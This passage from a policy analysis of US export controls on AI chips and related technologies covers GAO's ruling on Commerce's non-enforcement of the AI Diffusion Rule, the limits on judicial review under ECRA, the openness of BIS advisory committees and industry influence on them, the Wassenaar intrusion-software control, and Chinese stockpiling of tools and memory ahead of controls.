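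The Congressional Review Act uses the APA's definition of a rule, which covers agency statements of future effect that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. GAO found that the policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule met this definition because Commerce had issued it, it applied to every company the AI Diffusion Rule covered, and it changed how Commerce would act from then on.

Commerce argued that the policy wasn't a final action either. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 D.C. Circuit decision under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, and that it has no bearing on when Congress can review a rule. GAO found the policy final in any case, because Commerce had identified no comment period or other step that might still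 change it.

Commerce also argued that it had merely used its discretion over enforcement. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, one on a policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally and one on ending a program that returned some migrants to Mexico. GAO found those cases different because immigration law still defined the rights of the people concerned, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole group of license, reporting and compliance requirements.

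GAO then considered the Congressional Review Act's three exceptions:

- **Rules of particular applicability.** These address a specific party and its circumstances. The press release applied to everyone subject to the EAR.
- **Rules on agency management or personnel.** These deal with internal matters such as leave and benefits. The press release mainly offered relief to industry.
- **Rules on agency organization, procedure or practice that don't substantially affect outsiders.** GAO accepted that the policy concerned agency practice, but found that it substantially affected exporters. Commerce itself had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

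GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

GAO's reasoning on the agency-practice exception is the most open to dispute, because GAO also held that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, which left exporters' duties formally unchanged. In 2024, GAO had applied the exception to the Education Department's temporary relief for student borrowers, partly because their duty to pay hadn't changed. But that relief lasted twelve months and interest kept accruing, while Commerce's policy had no end date and left the rule with no practical effect. These differences seem enough to separate the two cases. GAO's approach would be harder to apply to an agency that enforced a rule very rarely without announcing it.

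The decision had little direct effect because GAO can't compel an agency to submit a rule, and the Congressional Review Act limits what courts can do. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the press release or said whether it would. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which by Senate practice starts the period for a disapproval resolution. But a resolution would have taken effect only if the president signed it against his own administration's policy or Congress overrode his veto.

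Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Exporters could argue that they had relied on the press release, but a later administration might not accept that argument.

The press release had also put an older control in doubt. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips were going to another country. BIS had moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Once Commerce stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year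 after the press release, saying the requirement remained fully in force. BIS did not rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until the November 2026 interim final rule.

### What courts can still review

ECRA leaves some room for judicial review. The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in July 2022. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. The company sued, arguing that ECRA didn't allow Commerce to list a company for human rights abuses, and asked the court to suspend the listing while the case continued.

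Because of the exemption, the company couldn't rely on the APA and had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its legal powers. To win, it had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded those powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The court found that the company was unlikely to succeed, because Congress had named the protection of human rights among ECRA's foreign policy aims, which made Commerce's reading at least arguable.

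Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges in APA cases have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. But that decision rests on a section of the APA from which ECRA exempts BIS. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, but a company whose only objection is that BIS set a chip threshold in the wrong place has almost no chance in court.

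Companies have more protection when the government tries to punish them, because ECRA keeps the APA's hearing requirements for civil penalties. The 1979 Act also let a penalized company appeal to the D.C. Circuit, but ECRA's section on procedure does not repeat that right.

In March 2025 the State Department tried to widen the APA's foreign affairs exception by declaring that all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* quotes trade lawyers who expected the courts to judge this claim independently. A former official told the publication that the notice was unlikely to change export control rules soon, since ECRA already exempts them. It could matter more for BIS's restrictions on imports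 of Chinese connected cars and drones, which rest on a different statute.

The notice could also weaken the effect of a future repeal of ECRA's exemption. If courts accepted State's position, BIS could still use the foreign affairs exception in section 553 to skip the comment period for every export rule. But the exception covers only rulemaking procedure, so repeal would still give exporters a way to challenge a rule in court. The Administrative Conference of the United States had earlier recommended limiting the exception to matters that an executive order specifically required agencies to keep secret.

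### What Congress must be told

ECRA requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain the amendment's intent and rationale. The law sets no minimum notice period, gives neither committee a veto, and doesn't require anyone to publish the explanation. The duty applies only to amendments, so it probably doesn't cover "is informed" letters or decisions to stop enforcing a rule whose text stays in place.

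The Congressional Review Act lets members of Congress force a debate on rules that BIS does submit. In March 2026, Warren and six other senators introduced *S. J. Res. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to overturn the suspension of the affiliates rule. The resolution reached the Senate's legislative calendar, according to *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (wtfvote.us, 2026).

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which became law on 19 August 2025, added a requirement that Commerce report on licenses to the same two committees at least once a year, subject to the availability of funds. For each license application, the report must give the applicant, the item and its classification number, the end user and its location, an estimated value, the submission date and the decision. It must also give the date, place and result of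 any check on how a buyer used the goods.

The statute covers exports only to parties that are both located in a Country Group D:5 country and on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users, so it does not cover a license to sell chips to an unlisted Chinese technology company. Everything in the report except aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, and Commerce must leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation. The first report was due by 19 August 2026. Neither Commerce nor the committees appear to have announced it, though Commerce could have delivered it confidentially.

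Under ECRA, the chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can obtain license information on request, and the full committee can release confidential material if it decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited his powers under ECRA when he published information on Nvidia's and AMD's licenses for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries were marked "Approved, not shipped". The public could see how BIS was applying its January policy only because Mast chose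 to publish the records.

### Is the exemption justified?

Supporters of the exemption can point to speed, secrecy and diplomacy. If BIS proposed a chip control and took comments for 60 days, Chinese buyers could stockpile chips in the meantime. BIS's reasons might also come from classified intelligence that it couldn't put in a public notice or defend in open court. And the government sometimes needs to change a rule as part of a deal. For example, the US agreed to suspend the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS did so in November 2025, within two weeks of the leaders' meeting.

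The Administrative Conference answered that the APA already allows for these situations through its exceptions for foreign affairs and good cause. BIS would have to justify skipping comments in each case, and judges would probably defer to it on security questions. This argument is persuasive for routine changes to the control list, but less so for urgent ones. A court could reject BIS's justification months later and suspend the control, and exporters could then ship chips that nobody could recall.

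These arguments mostly support skipping comments before a rule takes effect. They are weaker for rules that loosen controls, because a comment period on the H200 rule would not have given anyone a chance to stockpile the chips before a ban. They also give little reason to bar courts from reviewing a rule once it is in force. Congress could allow that review and still forbid judges to suspend a control while a case is pending. Classified evidence would still be a problem, but courts already review other government decisions that rely on it, including sanctions on foreign companies.

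## How firms and outside experts take part

BIS can usually write a rule without consulting anyone outside government, but its officials need to know which of a chip's specifications matter, who else sells the product and what an exporter can realistically check. Companies and researchers often know more about this than BIS does. They can share what they know through BIS's technical advisory committees, in written comments or when they ask how a rule applies to them. Some take their case to the White House instead. Companies must also by law check customers and report transactions, and BIS could not enforce most of its controls without these checks and reports.

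### The technical advisory committees

BIS sets up technical advisory committees of outside experts, mostly from industry, to advise it on controls. It had six in 2025. The subjects and meetings below come from the 2025 version of BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* and exclude meetings that BIS marked as canceled or postponed.

| Committee | Subject | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology | New technologies in every category of the control list | 3 |
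| Information Systems | Electronics, computers and telecommunications | 2 |
| Materials and Equipment | Nuclear, chemical and biological materials and equipment | 3 |
| Regulations and Procedures | How BIS implements and updates the EAR | 2 |
| Sensors and Instrumentation | Sensors and instruments | 2 |
| Transportation and Related Equipment | Navigation, marine and aerospace items | 2 |

Most of the advice is about how to describe a product and whether controlling it would work. The Information Systems committee, which covers chips, advises on technical specifications, the quantity and quality of what foreign suppliers can offer, and proposed changes to US and multilateral control lists, according to BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)*. The regulations committee deals with licensing procedures and the drafting of rules.

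In Section 1758, Congress gave the Emerging Technology committee a wider job. The committee must identify emerging and foundational technologies that may be developed over the next five or ten years, and it advises the interagency process that decides which of them to control. Commerce can also ask it to study how foreign governments buy into such technologies and hide their ownership. Each department in the interagency process should send someone to every meeting, so Defense and Energy can hear the advice directly instead of through BIS.

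The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members of all the committees. Members must be US citizens, are unpaid and can serve at most four years in a row. BIS has sometimes recruited them publicly, as in its *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2023). Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* (2025), any company that makes an item that is controlled, or that the government is considering controlling for national security reasons, can ask Commerce to set up a new committee.

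Members of the Emerging Technology committee now need much higher security clearances. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) required members to be able to qualify for a Secret clearance. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), filed in August, requires a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material, or the Energy Department's equivalent. Members still waiting for that clearance can take part in work that their current clearance allows. Congress had asked only that at least half of the members hold clearances high enough to see the classified information used in the interagency process.

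The new charter also requires a nondisclosure agreement and allows up to 50 members. It omits the 2024 bans on registered foreign agents and on representatives of companies controlled by a foreign government, and it drops the promise to seek nominations periodically. Other Commerce guidance may cover these points. BIS estimates that the committee costs $27,498 a year, including about a third of one employee's time.

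### Open and closed sessions

A meeting normally has a session that anyone can attend and a much longer one for members and officials. In May 2026, BIS announced in the Federal Register that the Emerging Technology committee would meet on 2 June. The open session, for public comments and industry presentations, was scheduled from 9:00 to about 9:15. The closed session could last from 9:30 until 4:00. The closed agenda covered US government strategy and possible changes to export control policy, and BIS encouraged participants to name technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be."

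Anyone could send the committee a written statement and, if time allowed, speak in the open session. BIS stated that there was "no option for virtual attendance" but then gave an email address and a deadline for people who wanted to attend virtually.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside groups that advise federal agencies, normally requires open meetings. An agency can close all or part of a meeting for reasons listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act. A Commerce official relied on two of these reasons for the June meeting. The first covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, which a company might need to reveal to explain why a proposed threshold would fail. The second covers information whose early release would be likely to "significantly frustrate" a planned government action, for example by setting off a rush of shipments.

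BIS could have closed the Emerging Technology committee's whole meeting without relying on either reason, because Section 1758 exempts that committee from the advisory committee law's requirements to hold open meetings, let the public take part and make its records available. The other five committees have no such exemption, so BIS needs a valid reason to close any part of their meetings.

### Meetings in 2025 and 2026

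The committees did not meet regularly in 2025. BIS says each one meets about four times a year, which would make 24 meetings, but its calendar shows only 14 that apparently took place. BIS canceled all seven meetings scheduled after 10 September. The government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November could explain six of them, but the seventh was scheduled for 9 December, after the shutdown had ended.

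Open sessions of BIS's advisory committees still lasted hours in June, but at each of the last five meetings before mid-September they lasted less than a minute, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). The regulations committee's open session on 9 September took 36 seconds. BIS had muted all the phone lines, so nobody from the public could speak. Judging by the dates, one of the five was the Materials and Equipment committee's meeting of 7 August, for which the Department of Commerce had announced a two-hour open session.

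BIS told some members that it planned to limit most open sessions to 15 minutes and require officials to get approval from senior leaders before giving updates in them. People in industry traced the change to the regulations committee's June meeting, where a BIS employee worried companies by telling the audience about what became the September 2025 affiliates rule.

Several former officials questioned whether the muted sessions complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The act gives interested people the right to attend, appear before *or* file statements with a committee, so BIS could argue that accepting written statements was enough. That argument would be harder to reconcile with BIS's own meeting notices, which told the public they could speak if time allowed.

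BIS also canceled the Emerging Technology committee's next meeting, due in November 2025. If the committee then did not meet until 2 June 2026, it went ten months without a meeting, although under Section 1758 it should meet at least every 120 days. The scheduled open session had also shrunk from the hour that BIS's Federal Register notice allowed for the meeting on 25 April 2025.

In late November 2026, BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* listed no upcoming meetings and only two committees, Emerging Technology and a new one on deregulation and simplification. The chips committee was missing, although BIS (2025) had renewed its charter until 2027. The regulations committee was also missing, and its two-year charter, which BIS (2024) adopted, would have expired in 2026 unless renewed. In August, the new committee's page, BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee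 (DASTAC)*, showed "Coming soon" in place of a description and list of members. Chip companies therefore seem to have lost the committee that dealt with their products, at a time when BIS was rewriting the chip rules.

BIS has published very little from these meetings. In November 2025, BIS's *TAC Meeting Schedule* (2025) linked to minutes for three of that year's 14 meetings, all three held in March or April. The Emerging Technology committee must write an annual report, and Congress wanted the committee's findings included in Commerce's own annual report to Congress. But BIS doesn't have to publish the committee's records, so outsiders can't easily find out which technologies it recommended controlling or whether BIS agreed.

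### Comments, questions and private requests

Anyone can comment on a rule when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invites comments, and BIS normally posts them on the government's public website. Some companies want to support their arguments with sales figures or design details that they don't want competitors to see. For the November 2026 rule on data centers, BIS asked these companies to file a confidential version, with a file name starting with "BC", and a public version, with a file name starting with "P". The company must mark each confidential page and explain which law allows it to withhold the information.

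BIS treats a file with neither prefix as public and posts it, so a company that misnames a file could publish its own secrets. BIS also encourages companies to print the public version and scan it, because readers can sometimes recover text blacked out on a computer. Redactions protect companies but make their comments harder to check, because other readers may see a claim that a control would ruin a business without seeing the figures behind it.

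The advisory committees have adopted a similar arrangement. In April 2025, BIS told the public in the Federal Register (2025) to leave confidential information out of anything they sent to the Emerging Technology committee, because it would be published. By May 2026, people could mark information as confidential, and committee members could then use it in the closed session.

A company that only wants to know how the existing rules apply to it can ask BIS privately. In a classification request, it describes a product and asks which entry on the control list covers it. It can also request an advisory opinion on whether a planned transaction needs a license or how BIS reads a particular provision. Under the EAR, BIS has 14 days to answer a classification request and 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion. A favorable advisory opinion doesn't oblige BIS to grant a license later.

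ECRA generally keeps both kinds of request confidential. This protects a company's plans, but two companies that ask the same question may get different answers without either finding out. BIS publishes some of its opinions, and these can affect a whole industry, as the 2009 opinion on remote computing did.

Many companies used to get quicker answers by calling or emailing an official. That became harder after March 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told employees to limit their conversations with companies. One industry lawyer told Export Compliance Daily that "we're all reading shadows on the wall." *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS, still describes Commerce as engaging less with industry while it emphasizes enforcement.

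Trade associations can help smaller companies be heard by sharing the cost of lawyers, and they let a company complain without being named. Morrison Foerster advised clients unhappy with the November 2026 rule to consider raising their concerns directly, through trade associations or in written comments. Besides looser controls, such groups ask for changes that would make the existing rules easier to follow. In 2024, a group called ISECS asked for more complete lists of restricted parties, a better online licensing system and more consistent license terms (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

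### Access above BIS

Large companies can also go to cabinet secretaries or the White House. This can matter more than anything they tell BIS, because BIS doesn't always make the decision. For example, a company that discussed remote computing only with BIS might never have reached the Treasury and National Security Council officials who wrote the November 2026 rule.

Nvidia has had access to the president that few companies could get. In July 2025 it announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump, and that the government had assured the company it would grant licenses to sell its H20 chip in China. The government had restricted the H20 three months earlier. The announcement doesn't prove that the meeting changed the policy, since the H20 was also an issue in trade talks with China.

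The public can see some of these contacts. OIRA must disclose its meetings with outsiders about draft rules it is reviewing, including who attended. This requirement doesn't cover rules that OIRA doesn't review, or companies' meetings with the National Security Council. Companies that lobby must also file quarterly reports on the subjects they raised and the agencies they contacted, but they don't have to describe what they asked for.

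### Duties to check and report

Even companies that don't want to influence export controls take part in them, because every exporter has to consider who its buyer is, what the buyer will do with the goods and whether the goods might end up somewhere else. BIS can inspect only a small share of shipments, so it relies on exporters to stop the bad ones it doesn't catch. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, said that BIS "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

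Many of these duties depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. BIS can also write to a company about a problem, which makes it harder to ignore. A post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog describes "red flag" letters, sent to more than twenty US companies, that named more than 600 foreign parties still selling dual-use items to Russia.

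Unlike "is informed" letters, these letters don't impose a license requirement. But a company that receives one and keeps selling to a named party will struggle to claim ignorance if the goods reach Russia. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* reports that BIS explained the high-probability standard in July 2024 guidance and used it the next month in a $5.8 million settlement with a US company.

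Factories that make chips for other companies have a more specific duty under what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. A factory can overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a by relying on performance figures from a designer in one of two groups. BIS names the "approved" designers in the EAR, and its first list in January 2025 included Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. "Authorized" designers have a more provisional status, originally open to companies from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries. A factory that relies on an authorized designer's figures must vet the designer and report the transactions to BIS.

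This arrangement gives BIS useful information without BIS examining every chip design itself. The burden falls largely on factories such as those of Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. It also falls on designers without either status, whose orders involve more checks and a greater risk of delay, particularly if the November 2026 rule's tighter limits apply to them.

The same rule requires data centers, foreign factories and chip exporters to check whether their customers have direct or indirect owners in Macau or a D:5 country. Through these checks and the reports exporters file, BIS therefore gets much of its information about the chip trade from companies with a financial interest in selling more chips.

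### Industry influence and who gets heard

Companies know the technology, but they profit from weak controls on what they sell. Some can also profit from strict controls, such as those on a rival's product. An approved chip designer, for example, has an advantage when factories find it harder to accept orders from unapproved designers. The Emerging Technology committee's members include a vice president for deposition products at Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools. Few people are better placed to judge which deposition tools matter, but the company has a lot of money at stake in which ones are controlled.

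BIS acknowledges that the members aren't neutral. Under the 2024 charter, private-sector members were to present "the views and interests of an entity, organization, or industry." The 2026 charter likewise has members from outside government serve as representatives, not as special government employees. Representatives are therefore not bound by the federal conflict-of-interest law that generally stops special government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. This is reasonable if officials treat the members' advice as well-informed lobbying, but risky if officials lack the expertise to question it.

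There is little direct evidence of how much the committees influence BIS, because outsiders can't compare the committees' recommendations with the rules that followed. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who spoke at the June 2025 meeting, told Export Compliance Daily that senior leaders rarely attended open sessions and that BIS never responded to her comments. BIS also canceled every committee meeting planned for the three months before the January 2026 H200 rule, so committee advice probably didn't persuade the government to issue it. This timing suggests that companies have more effective ways to get what they want.

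The published member lists give more support to the complaint that committees favor large, established companies. BIS's *Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee (RPTAC)* lists nine members, including people from Apple, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Renesas, but none from a university. BIS's *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC)* lists eleven, nearly all from companies such as DuPont, Danaher and Honeywell, and also none from a university. BIS had not published the names of the chips committee's members by March 2026.

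Six of the ten members of BIS's Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC) came from universities, and the other four came from General Dynamics, Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Applied Materials. Academics thus had a majority on the committee most focused on future technologies, but apparently had no seats on two of the committees that advised on existing controls. None of the three membership lists identifies anyone as coming from an advocacy group or a think tank, where many of the people who want stricter chip controls work.

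The conditions of membership help explain this. A large defense contractor can easily spare a cleared employee for several unpaid days in Washington, while a start-up may have nobody with a clearance. The citizenship requirement excludes many researchers at American universities. Raising the required clearance from Secret to Top Secret lets officials share more intelligence with the committee but will probably make both problems worse.

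BIS has some safeguards against one-sided advice. It promises to balance large and small firms "to the extent possible", limits industry members to four years in a row and has one of its employees approve each agenda. These help a little, but Commerce alone judges whether a committee is balanced. A House bill, H.R. 8284, would set stricter requirements. According to Congress Docket's *Export control technical advisory committees*, the bill would divide the seats on each committee equally among national security experts, industry specialists and academics. BIS would also have to publish the members' names and send minutes to two congressional committees within 30 days.

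Open sessions were also a safeguard because they let in people Commerce had not chosen. One former official recalled getting useful advice on trade rules from two freight forwarders who had dialed in. Matthew Borman, who worked at BIS for more than thirty years, said that apart from written comments there was "no other set mechanism for that kind of dialogue." Cutting these sessions probably did little to reduce the influence of companies whose executives can meet the president, but it did more harm to people like the freight forwarders, who had few other ways to reach BIS.

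## What public comment corrects and what advance notice gives away

Public comment can expose mistakes in a control before it takes effect, but announcing a control early gives buyers time to stock up. The best-documented mistake was in a 2013 control on hacking software. The evidence on stockpiling comes mostly from Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools and memory in 2023 and 2024. Publishing exact limits also lets companies design products that fall just below them.

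### The intrusion software control

After the Arab Spring of 2011, human rights groups complained that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then negotiated new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018). The 41 members agreed on the text in December 2013. *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), testimony to Congress by BIS's then assistant secretary, explains that the members had in mind products such as those of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France.

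The text defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then either to extract or change data or to make a program run outside instructions. Members chose not to control intrusion software itself, because anyone who forwarded an infected email abroad could have become an exporter without knowing it. They controlled two related things instead:

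- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- technology for developing intrusion software.

The main error was in the entry on technology, a term that includes information. A researcher who finds a security flaw often writes an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is dangerous. The software's maker needs the exploit and an explanation of how it works to repair the flaw quickly. But many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software, so the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher might then need a license to report a flaw to a company abroad.

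Researchers publicly raised problems with the text ten months before BIS proposed a rule. In July 2014, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina described ordinary engineering techniques that the definition would cover in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*. For example, to repair a server program without switching it off, engineers scan the computer's memory for code that a security feature has deliberately moved around, which "defeats" a protection. The text exempted debuggers, the tools programmers use to find faults, but a debugger component sold separately might not qualify. Bratus and colleagues also worried about software that writes exploits automatically, which helps developers decide which bugs to fix first.

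On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), that would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions. BIS read the technology entry as covering "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. It acknowledged that it did not know the rule's impact, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research and how many more license applications companies would have to file. The digital rights group EFF (2015) argued that the draft went well beyond what Wassenaar required and what Britain had done, so some of the problems came from BIS and not from the 2013 text.

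BIS received more than 260 comments in 60 days, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Martin and Willis (2015), of Google, wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rule could cover its emails, bug trackers and some conversations. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2016, Symantec, which then needed fewer than a dozen licenses, estimated that it would need at least 1,000 new ones. VMware described a flaw found by a researcher in Poland whose parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware staff in the United States and Canada handled the report, and a team in India wrote the repair. VMware would have needed several licenses to fix that one flaw.

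Companies have an interest in making a control sound expensive, and nobody checked these estimates. But the central complaint didn't depend on them, since anyone could check it by comparing the technology entry with how researchers report flaws. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said at the hearing that many of the comments were "right on the mark."

### Why the negotiators missed the error

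US officials thought they had agreed to a narrow control on a few commercial hacking products. BIS had shown the original idea to its technical advisory committees, which raised no objection. Symantec's witness at the House hearing gave two reasons why this check had failed. To her knowledge, no cybersecurity companies sat on the committees, and the committees had seen different wording from the text that Wassenaar adopted. Wolf said BIS did have a cybersecurity committee at the time, so the first reason is disputed, but nobody at the hearing contradicted the second.

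Officials and engineers also read the same words differently, as Wolf acknowledged. The officials knew which products they wanted to control and read the text with those in mind. *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, by the campaign group Privacy International, drew on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It reported that products had to be "specially designed" for intrusion to fall under the control, and concluded that vulnerability reports were safe. That phrase limited the entries for equipment and software, but the technology entry didn't repeat it.

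By the time of the hearing, 31 countries had already implemented the control, and the State Department said they had done so without apparent controversy. The lack of controversy is weak evidence that the text was harmless. Wolf testified that no other government had asked its industry for comments through a proposed rule, and VMware's witness said the other countries had no comparable security industries to harm.

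BIS began to doubt the text only when it had to write a US regulation based on it. BIS normally published Wassenaar changes as final rules, and Wolf called the decision to propose this one first "unprecedented". If BIS had followed its usual practice, the license requirement would have taken effect before most security companies knew it existed.

### The return to Wassenaar

In a letter of 1 March 2016, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States had proposed eliminating the technology control. All 41 members had to agree, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana pointed out, and they rejected narrower language that December. The US delegation tried again in 2017 and got three changes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes:

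- The hardware and software entries now covered tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower group than tools that merely communicate with it.
- The technology entries no longer covered information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- The software entry no longer covered products limited to basic updates and upgrades.

The second change fixed the main error but kept the broad definition of intrusion software, which Hinck thought might still cover some legitimate security tools.

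BIS issued the revised text as an interim final rule in October 2021. The rule added a license exception for most destinations, with restrictions on sales to certain governments and to users in countries such as China. It was to take effect after 90 days, on 19 January 2022. A week before that date, BIS postponed it to 7 March and said it might make further changes, according to International Trade Insights (2022).

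Almost seven years passed between the proposed rule and a binding US control, but the comment period lasted only two months. Renegotiation took most of the next two and a half years, and BIS then took nearly four more to publish a rule. The delay probably did little harm to security. BIS already controlled many of the products because they used encryption, and the companies that had prompted the control were European. Italy had given Hacking Team an export license under the new control, and the company's leaked emails revealed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan, according to Microsoft's witness at the House hearing.

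Comments would have been more useful before Wassenaar adopted the text in December 2013, when the United States could still have insisted on different wording as a condition of agreeing. After that, the United States had to persuade 40 other governments to change a control that most of them had already put into their own law.

### Chipmaking tools before the 2023 rules

Companies have little reason to stockpile information about security flaws, but they can stockpile chipmaking tools, which stay useful for years. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to a US request to control these tools. The Japanese rule took effect on 23 July and the Dutch rule on 1 September. But the Dutch government let ASML, which makes nearly all Dutch lithography machines (the tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon), ship some machines under existing licenses until the end of the year.

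Chinese customs data show a large rise in imports. The figures below come from Shen (2023), TechNode (2023), Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* and Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*.

| Period | Chinese imports | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2023 | $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines | +65% |
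| July to September 2023 | $8.75 billion of chipmaking equipment from all countries | +93% |
| November 2023 | 16 Dutch lithography machines, worth $763 million | +1,050% |
| January and February 2024 | 32 Dutch lithography machines | +256% |

By July, imports had passed the $2.36 billion in sales to China that ASML had forecast for all of 2023. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third.

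A rush to beat the deadline may not explain all of this. Bloomberg wrote in October 2023 that Chinese chipmakers had increased their orders ahead of the controls, but ASML gave a different explanation. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, the company says that most of the Chinese orders it filled in 2023 had been booked in 2022. Over the previous two years it had filled well under half of Chinese demand, because customers worldwide wanted more machines than it could make. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, Chinese buyers took their places in the queue.

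Delivery times support ASML's account. TechNode reports waits of six months to a year for chipmaking equipment, so most machines that arrived in the third quarter of 2023 must have been ordered by March at the latest, before the Dutch government published its rule at the end of June. ASML's new orders also fell 42 percent in the third quarter, which doesn't fit a last-minute buying rush, although that figure covers all countries.

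But some orders booked in 2022 may have been placed in anticipation of controls. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, and Chinese companies could guess that it would press its allies to follow. Press reports of the January 2023 agreement were another warning. Without monthly order dates for Chinese customers, nobody can distinguish buyers who feared a control from those who just needed a machine.

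Notice probably had more effect on when machines shipped. The 16 machines of November 2023 cost nearly $48 million each on average, which suggests many were the advanced immersion type that the Dutch rule partly covered. But the late surge may have had other causes. The South China Morning Post linked it to new US rules in October as well as to the Dutch and Japanese ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases increase 1,050% in November* noted that China's largest chipmaker was raising its investment and that analysts disagreed about the cause.

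Imports fell by 45 percent from the previous quarter at the start of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. If that compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 percent. The drop should have been much larger if the deadline had driven most of the purchases, so Chinese chipmakers evidently wanted many machines that the new rules didn't restrict. China imported $27.4 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, up 46 percent, according to Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. Advance notice can explain only part of that increase, and how much is unknown.

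### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

The evidence on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used with AI processors, is stronger because the period between announcement and compliance was short. BIS announced its control on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply from 31 December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers in that month, The Decoder reports. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives the same number and values the stacks at more than $1 billion.

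SemiAnalysis put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. At the same rate, the 7 million stacks from that month would supply more than 850,000 processors. SemiAnalysis (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend processors of all types in 2025. If these estimates are right, the 29 days between announcement and compliance gave China's main AI chip designer at least a year's supply of a component it could not easily replace.

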